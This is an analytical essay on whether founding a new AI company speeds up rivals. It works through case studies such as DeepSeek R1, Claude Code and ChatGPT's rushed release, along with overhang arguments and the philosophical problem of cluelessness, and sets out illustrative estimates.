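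In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Dario Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers towards reasoning models around the end of that year, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Daily Sabah carried the Reuters report in June 2026.

In this case, the direction of research changed. There is no sign that o1 led Anthropic to spend more in total or to bring forward a model it had already planned. But o1 may have saved Anthropic from trying approaches that don't work. The response rate, r, doesn't include this gain because it measures only extra effort.

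Anthropic would probably have turned to reasoning models without OpenAI's o1, though it is hard to know when. DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025, but its researchers had also seen o1, so that release doesn't show what would have happened without it. Anthropic's research plans from the summer of 2024, before o1 came out, would be better evidence. If those plans already included a large project on reasoning, o1 changed little beyond that project's priority.

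Developers can learn what works from one another even if they are not rivals. Anthropic could have learned as much from o1 if it had been built by a university that wasn't competing for customers. Developers that agreed to stop competing for customers would therefore still speed one another up, unless they also kept their results to themselves.

### Money

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. Nadella and Scott (2019) discussed the deal that June in an email exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The emails are unusually good evidence of motive because neither man was writing for the public.

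Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, admitted to Satya Nadella, its chief executive, that he had at first dismissed the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as a contest in game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft took about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even though it had the template. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, which gave it a year to put the model into products and move on. Scott saw the results in Google's search engine and in Gmail, whose autocomplete he called "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning and that he had become "very, very worried".

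Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) wrote that the exchange would ultimately kick-start Microsoft's investment in AI, and Engadget made a similar claim in its headline, *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. Nadella's wording suggests a slightly different account, in which he already wanted the deal and thought Scott's email stated the reasons well. Microsoft may have had other reasons too, some of which may be hidden by the heavy redactions in the published copy.

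Microsoft invested more in this case, and fear of Google was plainly one of the causes. It is harder to say how much of the investment depended on OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have been behind Google and had a reason to spend. It could have built up its own teams, although Scott thought they were too small to grow quickly, or backed another laboratory. The billion dollars is therefore better evidence of how Google's lead affected Microsoft than of how much money OpenAI's entry brought into the field.

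Competition can also affect when companies raise money. OpenAI had told some investors that it might go public as early as September 2026. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to list, and OpenAI did the same a week later. Daily Sabah describes the two companies as racing to list first, and reports that Altman clashed with his chief financial officer over the timetable. The pressure was probably real, but a company that hopes to list in September has to file some months earlier, so OpenAI might have filed in June anyway.

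### Product focus

Anthropic released Claude Code, a command-line tool that uses its models to write software, in late February 2025. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April and a web version in May, which the technology publication Every describes as a response. The order of events fits that description, but two months is a short time to conceive and build a product, so OpenAI may have been working on Codex CLI before Claude Code came out.

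Better evidence comes from the following year. Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025, and OpenAI then moved more of its resources into Codex. In March 2026 Simo told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that the company could not let "side quests" distract it, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. About a week later OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. It also dropped video from its plans for ChatGPT and gave up handling purchases for shoppers, as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports. The Next Web adds that the company halted OpenAI for Science.

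Simo named Anthropic to the people who had to carry out the change, so Anthropic very likely played some part. But OpenAI had other reasons to cut these projects. Sora used a lot of computing power and earned little, and Axios links its closure to a shortage of chips and a possible stock market listing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a podcast that the company did not have enough computing power even for a personal assistant and Codex. A company in that position would probably have closed Sora eventually. Anthropic's success better explains why OpenAI put its resources into coding than why it took them away from video.

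This was mainly a change in products and in how OpenAI divided its staff and chips. There is no public evidence that its total investment rose because of Claude Code. The response rate was positive for coding and negative for video, so an analyst who looked only at Codex would greatly overstate the overall rate. The change could either speed up or slow down research. OpenAI stopped a scientific programme, but its researchers write a lot of software, so a better coding tool may speed up their work more than a better video app would have.

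### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's reply

DeepSeek was much closer to a newcomer when it released R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. Anyone could download the model, and DeepSeek's app soon replaced ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's store. On 27 January, Altman called R1 impressive, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and added, "we will pull up some releases." This looks like the plainest admission by any AI executive that a new competitor made their company move faster.

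OpenAI announced some of its plans before R1 came out, so it is possible to check whether R1 changed them. In December 2024 it previewed two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. On 17 January, three days before DeepSeek released R1, Altman said OpenAI had finished a version of o3-mini and would launch it in a couple of weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) adds that the company had planned to release o3-mini by the end of January and the full o3 after that.

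| | Plan or practice before R1 | What OpenAI did after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Release by the end of January | Released it on 31 January |
| Full o3 | Release some time after o3-mini | Dropped it as a separate product in February, restored it in April |
| Reasoning models for free users | None available | Included o3-mini in free ChatGPT on 31 January |
| Display of a model's reasoning | Limited | Showed more of o3-mini's reasoning from early February |

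DeepSeek's R1 did not bring forward the release of OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out exactly two weeks after Altman had said it would take a couple of weeks. The title of Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) is accurate about the order of events, but that order does not show that R1 sped up the release.

The full o3 did not come early. On the day o3-mini came out, OpenAI's executives said on Reddit that o3 would follow in the coming months, according to McKay's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*. In February Altman announced that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed this in early April and promised o3 within a couple of weeks, as Beebom's *OpenAI Delays GPT-5* recounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* reports his explanation that combining everything in one system had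 proved harder than expected and that GPT-5 could be much better than OpenAI had first thought. Neither reason concerns DeepSeek. GPT-5 came out in August.

R1 may have influenced what OpenAI offered more than when it offered it. OpenAI (2025) announced that o3-mini was the first reasoning model it had made available to free users. R1 was free, so OpenAI had a reason to match it, though it might already have planned to. A week later OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 already did. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, linked the change to R1. In TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI attributed it to user requests. Both explanations could be true, because people who had watched R1 reason were likely to ask for the same from ChatGPT.

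Altman also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness and needed a different open-source strategy. In the same answer he noted that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), so his remarks showed a change of attitude more than a commitment.

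Altman's original posts were fairly clear that OpenAI would keep to its research plans. After promising to bring releases forward, he wrote that "mostly we are excited to continue to execute on our research roadmap", as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told reporters that R1 was on par with where OpenAI had been some months earlier, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. If so, OpenAI learned little from R1 about what was possible, though it may have learned something about cost. But Altman expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in previous years, which could have given it a reason to hurry later.

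On investment, he wrote that more computing power was now more important than ever. But OpenAI had considered computing power important since at least 2017, and he announced no new spending in the post. A cheap and capable competitor could just as well have frightened investors into giving OpenAI less money.

Altman may still have kept his promise in ways this record doesn't show. OpenAI may have brought forward products it had never announced, so outsiders would have no announced date to compare with the actual one. R1 may also have kept o3-mini on schedule. AI companies often miss their own dates, as OpenAI did with o3, and a release that would otherwise have been a month late counts as accelerated even if it arrives on the promised day. This is not very likely for o3-mini, since OpenAI had finished the model before R1 appeared and had little left to do except launch it.

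## Why the effect is hard to estimate before entry

Before entry, a founder has to forecast both what will happen if the company enters and what would happen if it didn't. An analyst looking back can observe what happened after the company entered, and has to estimate only what would have happened otherwise. Even that is difficult. Altman's posts and OpenAI's announced dates leave much uncertain about what DeepSeek's R1 changed, and Liang Wenfeng didn't have even that evidence when he founded DeepSeek in 2023.

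### One industry and no comparison group

An economist can estimate how a new supermarket affects local prices by comparing a hundred towns where one opened with a hundred similar towns where none did. The comparison works because a supermarket in one town hardly affects prices in another. Statisticians call this condition "no interference", meaning that the outcome for each unit (here, a town) does not depend on which other units received the treatment.

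Competition violates the assumption that a newcomer leaves some companies unaffected. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers, buy chips from the same few manufacturers and read one another's papers, so a newcomer affects even the companies it doesn't compete with directly.

Suppose a newcomer sells to programmers, as incumbent A does, while incumbent B sells to hospitals. Without the newcomer, A and B would each have raised their spending by 10 units. With it, A raises its spending by 30, and B by 20 because it has to stop its engineers from leaving for A. An analyst who uses B as the comparison subtracts 20 from 30 and concludes that the entry added 10 units, when it added 30 (20 at A and 10 at B). The analyst can also overestimate the effect. If A gets its extra 20 units by outbidding B for chips, A's spending rises by 30 and B's falls by 10. The analyst then estimates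 an effect of 40, although the combined spending of A and B is the same as it would have been without the newcomer.

Past entries are a poor substitute for a comparison group because there have been only a handful, and the industry changed between them. In 2015, $1 billion in commitments made OpenAI look like a serious competitor to Google. By October 2026, Google expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investment in a single year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Even an accurate estimate of how strongly Google responded to OpenAI in 2015 would be a weak guide to how it would respond to a newcomer today.

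### Secret plans and mistaken beliefs

A founder needs to know what her rivals would do without her, but they keep their plans secret. Before ChatGPT came out, outsiders could not tell whether Google would launch its own chatbot in a few months or never.

Rivals also react to what they believe about a newcomer, which may be false. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out after hearing a rumour about Anthropic. Exaggeration can have a similar effect. Say that rivals add b units of effort for each unit they think the newcomer is making. If its real effort is e but they believe it is E, they add bE, so

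r = b × E/e

OpenAI's nonprofit raised only about $135 million of the $1 billion it had announced. If its rivals had added one dollar for every ten they thought it had (an invented figure), they would have added $100 million. That is about $0.74 for each dollar OpenAI actually raised, so r would have been about 0.74 instead of 0.1. A founder who talks up her company to impress recruits may therefore also be raising r.

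Secrecy does not reliably reduce a newcomer's effect on its rivals. Emery and colleagues argue that a competitor who overestimates a rival may invest too much in getting ahead, as with the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The government went ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Emery and colleagues also cite a model in which competitors who are behind work harder if they don't know it. A newcomer that hides a large lead might therefore keep its rivals racing when they would have given up had they known.

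### When the starting facts do not settle the outcome

In late 2026 the industry may have been in the middle range of danger, where firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can settle into either racing or pacing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei called that September for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. All of them could have been sincere and still kept racing for fear that the others would. A founder entering that autumn could have known every rival's staff, chips and finances and still not known whether the new company would ruin a chance of restraint or make no difference.

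An average is a bad summary of a forecast with two very different outcomes. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that rivals ignore the new developer and a 20 per cent chance that they abandon their restraint and add 200 units. The expected response is 40 units, but the actual response will be either 0 or 200, and the developer needs to plan for both.

### A range that includes zero

After thinking about these problems, a founder might put d between 0.3 and 0.9 and r between −0.3 and 0.9. The factor 1 − d + r, which gives net added effort per unit of her own, is lowest when d is 0.9 and r is −0.3:

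1 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.2

It is highest when d is 0.3 and r is 0.9:

1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.6

So an entrant that makes an effort of 100 units might reduce the industry's total by 20 or raise it by 160.

Some values in that range are more plausible than others. If every combination of d and r is equally likely, the factor averages 0.7, and the chance that entry reduces total effort is only about 3 per cent, because d has to be near its maximum while r is near its minimum. But a high d may come with a low r. When chips are scarce, d is high, and r is low because rivals cannot easily buy more in response. If r falls steadily from 0.9 to −0.3 as d rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance that entry reduces total effort increases to 11 per cent.

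The sign of the effect is much less certain for harm than for effort. Entry reduces total harm only if the ratio h/H is less than d − r. If every combination is again equally likely, the chances are as follows.

| Entrant's harm per unit of effort | Chance that entry reduces total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Half as much as other developers | 33% |
| The same as other developers | 3% |

On these numbers, a founder who is right that she would do half as much harm as her rivals would still probably make things worse. The ranges are only illustrative, and someone who knows the industry well might narrow them. Learning about r would help her more than learning about d, because the highest and lowest values of the factor would be 0.6 apart if she knew r exactly and 1.2 apart if she knew d exactly.

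### Whether an earlier release slows progress later

The calculation so far covers a single period, but an entrant that speeds up progress now may slow it later by using up an overhang. An overhang is capability that existing chips, money or knowledge would allow but that nobody has yet built or released. If the entrant uses it up early, less remains for a sudden jump afterwards.

Paul Christiano made a similar argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* about his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF makes models more useful, so critics said his research had sped up AI. He replied that other people would have developed it anyway once it mattered commercially, and that avoiding it would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would then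 have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes his essay and disputes it.

He thought the same about money. If developers spend less on training now, they can increase spending more quickly later, from a lower starting point. He therefore preferred a training run for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He also expected most of the useful safety research to happen once people could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so he wanted that stage to last as long as possible.

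When Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, criticised the essay, Christiano replied that making AI look a year more advanced today could plausibly bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chips and training staff take time. If a year just before powerful AI arrives is worth twice as much as a year now, the gain and the loss cancel out. He still thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than people who ignored overhangs believed.

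A simple example shows how the argument works and what it depends on. The best AI model starts at 20 points. The ceiling, which is the most that existing chips would allow, starts at 40 points and rises by 10 a year. Developers improve their models by 10 points a year until a popular product shows what AI can do, then by 20 points a year until they reach the ceiling. After that, their models improve only as fast as the ceiling rises. The product comes out in either year 0 or year 2.

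In the last two columns, the product also attracts money for chip factories. The factories take two years to build, after which the ceiling rises by 15 points a year instead of 10.

| Year | Product in year 0 | Product in year 2 | Product in year 0, new factories | Product in year 2, new factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
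| 3 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 105 | 95 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 110 |

Without new factories, Christiano's argument holds. Suppose models become dangerous at 80 points. They reach that level in year 4 regardless of when the product comes out, but researchers get two years with models between 60 and 80 points if it comes out early and only one if it comes out later. With new factories, the early product brings the dangerous level forward by eight months, and every later milestone too. Researchers then get sixteen months with models between 60 and 80 points instead of twelve. A founder would have to decide whether four more months of better research are worth reaching the dangerous level eight months sooner.

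Christiano's critics mostly doubted that the ceiling stays fixed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that using up an overhang is clearly harmless only if somebody else is almost certain to use it up anyway, and if doing it early doesn't attract money or lead to new ideas. Entrants will rarely meet the second condition, because a successful product usually attracts money.

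Conjecture also objected that small gains compound, and drew a graph in which a "small increase" in progress brings dangerous AI much sooner. Readers pointed out that the increase in the graph was roughly a doubling, and that if capability grows exponentially, jumping ahead by a year's progress brings every later milestone forward by only one year. Conjecture answered with the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion in investment, which then grows by 20 per cent a year. If the field was already investing $20 billion and growing at the same rate, the extra money puts it about six months ahead. Ten years later the extra money has grown to more than $12 billion, but the field is still only about six months ahead.

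The same arithmetic is also a problem for Christiano's argument, because if progress is exponential, a field that gets six months ahead stays six months ahead. His argument works only if something slower than the developers, such as chip production, limits progress. Another participant described unpublished data on AI and other technologies in which proportional growth did not slow after large advances. The dataset was small and nobody had analysed it rigorously, so it is only a weak reason to doubt that slower growth later offsets a large advance.

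*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023, argues that a pause in large training runs would also reduce investment in chips, research and staff, so developers would not fully catch up when it ended. A commenter replied that after three years they could train a model with about 32,000 times as much effective computing power as before: 64 times from three generations of chips, 64 times from better algorithms and 8 times from bigger budgets. This assumes a new generation of chips every year, each four times as good as the last. The two generations he used as his example came out about two years apart, and at that pace the total is nearer 4,000. That would still be a very large jump, but it requires budgets to double every year while nobody is allowed to train a larger model. A pause also stops every developer, whereas if a single newcomer stays out, the others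 go on using up the overhang, so much less of it builds up.

Investment has grown very quickly since Christiano wrote. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* calculates that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose by about 70 per cent a year after March 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. On that trend they would spend $770 billion in 2026, and in October the first four alone expected to spend $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald says those four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. So there is no sign yet that spending early has left less to spend later. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive said that growth had been particularly strong since the launch of ChatGPT.

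That fits the columns with new factories better than those without, but it doesn't refute Christiano. Nobody knows how much the companies would have spent if the first popular chatbot had come out two years later, and he never said when the slowdown would come, so it may still be ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole because they started with a small share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as total production. Investors may also lose patience. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day at the end of October 2026, after it reported slower advertising growth and kept its spending plans, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion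 AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

The overhang argument gives a founder reason to discount the acceleration she expects to cause, perhaps by half if she accepts Christiano's guess. It is a weak reason to ignore that acceleration altogether, and an even weaker one if her company plans to raise billions of dollars that would otherwise have gone outside AI.

### Estimators who gain from entry

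The founder is often the person best placed to estimate an entry's effect, but she may become rich and famous if she decides that it is harmless. Conjecture argued that money and prestige favour work on AI capabilities so strongly that people will find reasons for it faster than reasons against it. It wanted anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of safety to have an overwhelming case, not just a plausible one.

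In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind disagreed, saying he had not noticed such incentives there and thought safety researchers were influenced far more by one another than by the wider world. Another participant admitted to a different bias. He badly wanted his own high estimate of the danger to be wrong, and spent a lot of willpower resisting wishful thinking. Neither is a founder with shares in the company, and Conjecture's worry seems to apply much more strongly to founders than to salaried researchers. Critics can have interests too. Conjecture was itself an AI company, and someone who has publicly condemned a rival has a reason to resist concluding that it did no harm.

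Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten, and that it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He had an obvious interest in finding a small effect, but he called the estimate a wild guess and gave numbers, which let other people dispute the size of the effect.

Even if founders' estimates are unbiased, one of them is likely to start a harmful company, because each can enter without the others' consent. Suppose ten people are considering founding a similar company whose true value is −1, meaning it would do slightly more harm than good. Each estimates the value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2. Each then has a 31 per cent chance of wrongly getting a positive number, so there is a 97.5 per cent chance that at least one of them does and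 founds the company. A founder who finds that equally well-informed people have considered the same idea and declined should therefore lower her own estimate.

### Acting on effects nobody can foresee

Every entry also has consequences that its founders can't foresee, and some philosophers think this is a problem for anyone who chooses actions by their consequences. In 2000 James Lenman used this to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, lays out the argument that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be, and so no idea what consequentialism gives us reason to do. According to the argument, an adequate moral theory has to guide us, so consequentialism is not adequate.

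Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, replied to him in 2016 in *Cluelessness*. She considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and when they conceive children, and so which children are born. Everything those children do is then a consequence of the help. The effects multiply in this case, contrary to an old response that the effects of an act fade like ripples on a pond.

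The effects of an act don't cancel out either. If an act has 100 independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, their total will typically be about 8 units away from zero, and with 10,000 effects it will be about 80. Although the total shrinks relative to the number of effects, it grows relative to the one unit of good the act was meant to do. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

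She doesn't think this matters for deciding what to do. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant who would not otherwise have existed, but so might walking on. With no reason to think either more likely, a person should give both the same probability. The possible tyrant then affects the expected value of both acts equally, so the foreseeable benefit to the old lady makes helping the better choice. Unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expectation, even though the actual effects do not.

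This reply relies on the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probability to possibilities they have no evidence to choose between. Lenman rejected the principle, and it has a well-known flaw, which is that the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Greaves gives the example of a book that somebody is about to take from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if they are ten different colours, it is a tenth. The estimates of d and r above have the same flaw. If every value of r between −0.3 and 0.9 is equally likely, the chance that entry reduces total effort is about 3 per cent. A founder who instead thinks r is as likely to be negative as positive, and has no other evidence, gets about 6 per cent.

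In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason granted that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argued that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality. This seems right in the old lady example. People who refused to treat the tyrant's two possible origins as equally likely could not decide anything, whatever their moral theory.

Greaves accepts that indifference fails in what she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases there are reasons to expect an act's less predictable effects to be systematically good, different reasons to expect them to be systematically bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Founding an AI company fits this description well. Competition may push rivals to cut their safety testing, or rivals may copy the newcomer's safety practices. Each effect follows from a mechanism that can be studied, and nothing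 makes the two equally strong, so they lack the symmetry of the tyrant's two possible births.

A hypothetical case shows why such reasons do not cancel. Entry does 10 units of harm if competition makes rivals careless and 6 units of good if they copy the newcomer's caution. The founder's evidence supports any probability of carelessness between 20 and 60 per cent, so the expected effect is anywhere from +2.8 to −3.6. If the opposing effects cancelled, adding one unit of certain good, such as a cheap medical tool that only her company would build, would make entry the better choice. But the range only moves to between +3.8 and −2.6, and she is still unsure whether entry would do more good than harm.

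Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. This matters more for the old lady example than for a founder's decision, which is already complex on Greaves's account. Joanna Burch-Brown is more optimistic in *Clues for Consequentialists*, her reply to Lenman. She argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can follow strategies based on them even if they can't foresee the results of a single act. Telling the truth and keeping promises are plausible candidates, because people have tried them many times. Founding a careful AI company has no such record, so Burch-Brown's argument can help a founder decide how to run the company but hardly whether to start it.

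### What a careful forecast can still do

In the LessWrong discussion of Conjecture's graph, a critic asked the company to write down equations and put numbers in them. Conjecture declined, saying that nobody understands progress well enough for this to be worth the time. But rough numbers are useful even when nobody trusts them, because they expose mistakes, and in this case a little arithmetic was enough to show that the "small increase" was a doubling.

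A founder could begin by writing down what she would do if she did not start the company. If there is a 60 per cent chance that she would stay with her employer (d = 0.9) and a 40 per cent chance that she would leave frontier work (d = 0.4), the weighted average of d is 0.7. Writing this down stops her from later assuming whichever alternative makes the company look best.

She can then work out which values of r would change her decision. If she expects to do half as much harm per unit of effort as her rivals, entry reduces total harm only if d − r is more than 0.5. If d is 0.7, r has to be below 0.2. If she thinks r could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9, most of that range is above 0.2, and she would need good evidence about her rivals before entering.

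Finally, she can make dated predictions about particular rivals and leave them with somebody who has no stake in the company. She might give Google a 40 per cent chance of releasing a similar product within six months of her launch, and a 25 per cent chance of releasing one by the same date if she stays out. The difference, 15 percentage points, is her estimate of how much her launch will influence that release. If she launches, she can test only the first prediction against what happens. She can check the second only against Google's earlier plans, if an email or a court case ever reveals them. But if she makes ten predictions like the first and rivals release in nine cases, she has been underestimating how quickly they move, and she should find out whether they were already that far along or were hurrying because of her.

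## What can be established afterwards, with the release of ChatGPT as the test case

Rivals' plans sometimes become public later. OpenAI's staff have talked to journalists for years about the release of ChatGPT, and an analyst can use their accounts to estimate what the company would have done in late 2022 without pressure from a competitor.

### From a withheld chatbot to a two-week deadline

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. TIME reports that training ended in the summer, and that Dario Amodei held Claude back partly because he did not want to trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Two years later he still suspected this had been the right decision, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

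Anthropic's public explanation for holding Claude back came only after ChatGPT's release, when it had an interest in looking like the careful company. But the explanation fits its actions. As a startup of about fifty people, it passed up a good chance of fame and money, and by its own account it began to release Claude only once publicly available models had nearly caught up.

OpenAI was working on chatbots too. John Schulman, the co-founder who led the work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022 and that his team spent most of the year building a chat assistant on top of it. About fifty friends and relatives tried a prototype, and roughly one in ten used it every day, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). GPT-4 finished training in August. Schulman recalled that its first versions impressed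 people at OpenAI so much that they forgot about chat for a while.

Other OpenAI employees were building what they called a "super-assistant", according to a June 2026 Reuters investigation that Inside Retail reprinted. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had at one point considered launching it with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. Altman ordered his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and one of the four people recalled that they suddenly had two weeks to ship it.

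The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Much of the system already existed, so the engineers focused on testing it for security problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Most employees who guessed in an internal poll expected 10,000 to 50,000 users, but ChatGPT passed a million within five days.

### Conflicting accounts of the decision

To show that the rumours caused the early release, an analyst has to show that OpenAI would not have released ChatGPT in November without them (a but-for test). The published accounts give different reasons for the decision.

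Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives feared competitors would release chatbots first, and hoped that an early release with an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), like Reuters, connects the rush to rumours about Anthropic in particular.

Forbes gave another explanation in the same month as Roose, in an article that Willison (2025) quotes. According to the article, Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, but changed their minds in November. By then, those tools had failed to catch on inside the company, and products like Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were attracting enormous interest.

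Two OpenAI researchers, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished, but Schulman and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said in a CNBC interview quoted by OODA Loop that the executives spent a whole meeting discussing whether to release the chatbot at all. OpenAI was short of chips and mostly saw itself as a supplier to developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it".

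| Account | Who decided | Reason for releasing in November |
|---|---|---|
| Roose, February 2023 | OpenAI's executives | Fear that rivals would release first; feedback for GPT-4 |
| Forbes, February 2023 | Altman and colleagues | Specialised tools had failed; Stable Diffusion had taken off |
| The Verge, December 2024 | Schulman, with Altman's support | Belief in giving people AI early |
| Reuters, June 2026 | Altman | Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot |

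The accounts can be reconciled. Altman may have acted because of Anthropic while Schulman argued for the same release on principle, and the engineers may have heard mostly Schulman's argument. The failure of the specialised tools explains why OpenAI went back to a general chatbot, but not why it set a two-week deadline over a national holiday. Stable Diffusion explains the date even less well because it had come out in August, as Nolan points out in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*. Facebook had just withdrawn Galactica, a bot that made up research, which gave OpenAI a reason to wait. Of the reasons on record, fear of a competitor best explains the hurry.

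The memories of four anonymous people after three and a half years would be weak evidence on their own. Roose's report strengthens them because he published it about nine weeks after the launch, before Anthropic had released Claude and when few people had anything to gain from exaggerating Anthropic's influence. But the reports may share sources, so they may not be independent. Fedus and Kim spoke under their own names, but they were OpenAI employees, and OpenAI would presumably rather be seen as having released ChatGPT on principle than out of fear.

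### How much earlier ChatGPT came out

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have released ChatGPT with GPT-4, it released ChatGPT about three and a half months early because of a rival that had not released anything.

That figure is less exact than it sounds, because OpenAI had considered a March launch without committing itself to one. Schulman might have persuaded his colleagues to release the chatbot in November anyway, or the March launch might have slipped. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a November release, a 60 per cent chance of a release in March and a 20 per cent chance of one in June. The expected acceleration is then

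0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 3.4 months

The probabilities are guesses, but they show that considerable doubt about the plan need not change the estimate much when the possible errors lie in both directions. By hurrying, OpenAI also gave the public a weaker chatbot than the March product, which would have run on GPT-4.

The effect of the rumours is also different from the effect of Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude, and from the effect of its founding.

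| History | When the public first gets a chatbot of this kind |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude in the summer | About August or September 2022 |
| Anthropic withholds Claude and rumours reach OpenAI (what happened) | 30 November 2022 |
| Anthropic withholds Claude and no rumours reach OpenAI | Probably about March 2023 |
| Amodei and his colleagues never leave OpenAI | Unknown |

By holding Claude back, Anthropic seems to have delayed the public's first chatbot of this kind by about three months. The delay would have been about six months if nobody at OpenAI had heard of the project. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have heard no such rumours, but Amodei and his colleagues might still have been at OpenAI throughout 2022. They had built much of the technology behind ChatGPT, so they could have got a chatbot ready sooner, but they could also have argued against releasing it. The evidence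 about the two weeks in November does not show which they would have done, so we cannot use it to estimate how Anthropic's founding changed the date.

### Research, investment and the date of advanced AI

OpenAI had finished training both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before it heard the rumours, so the rumours cannot have changed when it was first able to build either model. There is also no sign that they changed when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out in the month that OpenAI had reportedly considered.

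ChatGPT's release could have affected OpenAI's later research. Within weeks OpenAI was using feedback from users to correct faults such as long-winded answers, which it could not have done on that scale with fifty testers. But the launch also took up the time of people who might otherwise have worked on new models. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which effect was larger.

ChatGPT's effect on investment depends on when the boom would have started without the November launch. According to Business Insider, Greg Brockman wrote a year later that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4. If they were right, the boom would have begun in the spring of 2023.

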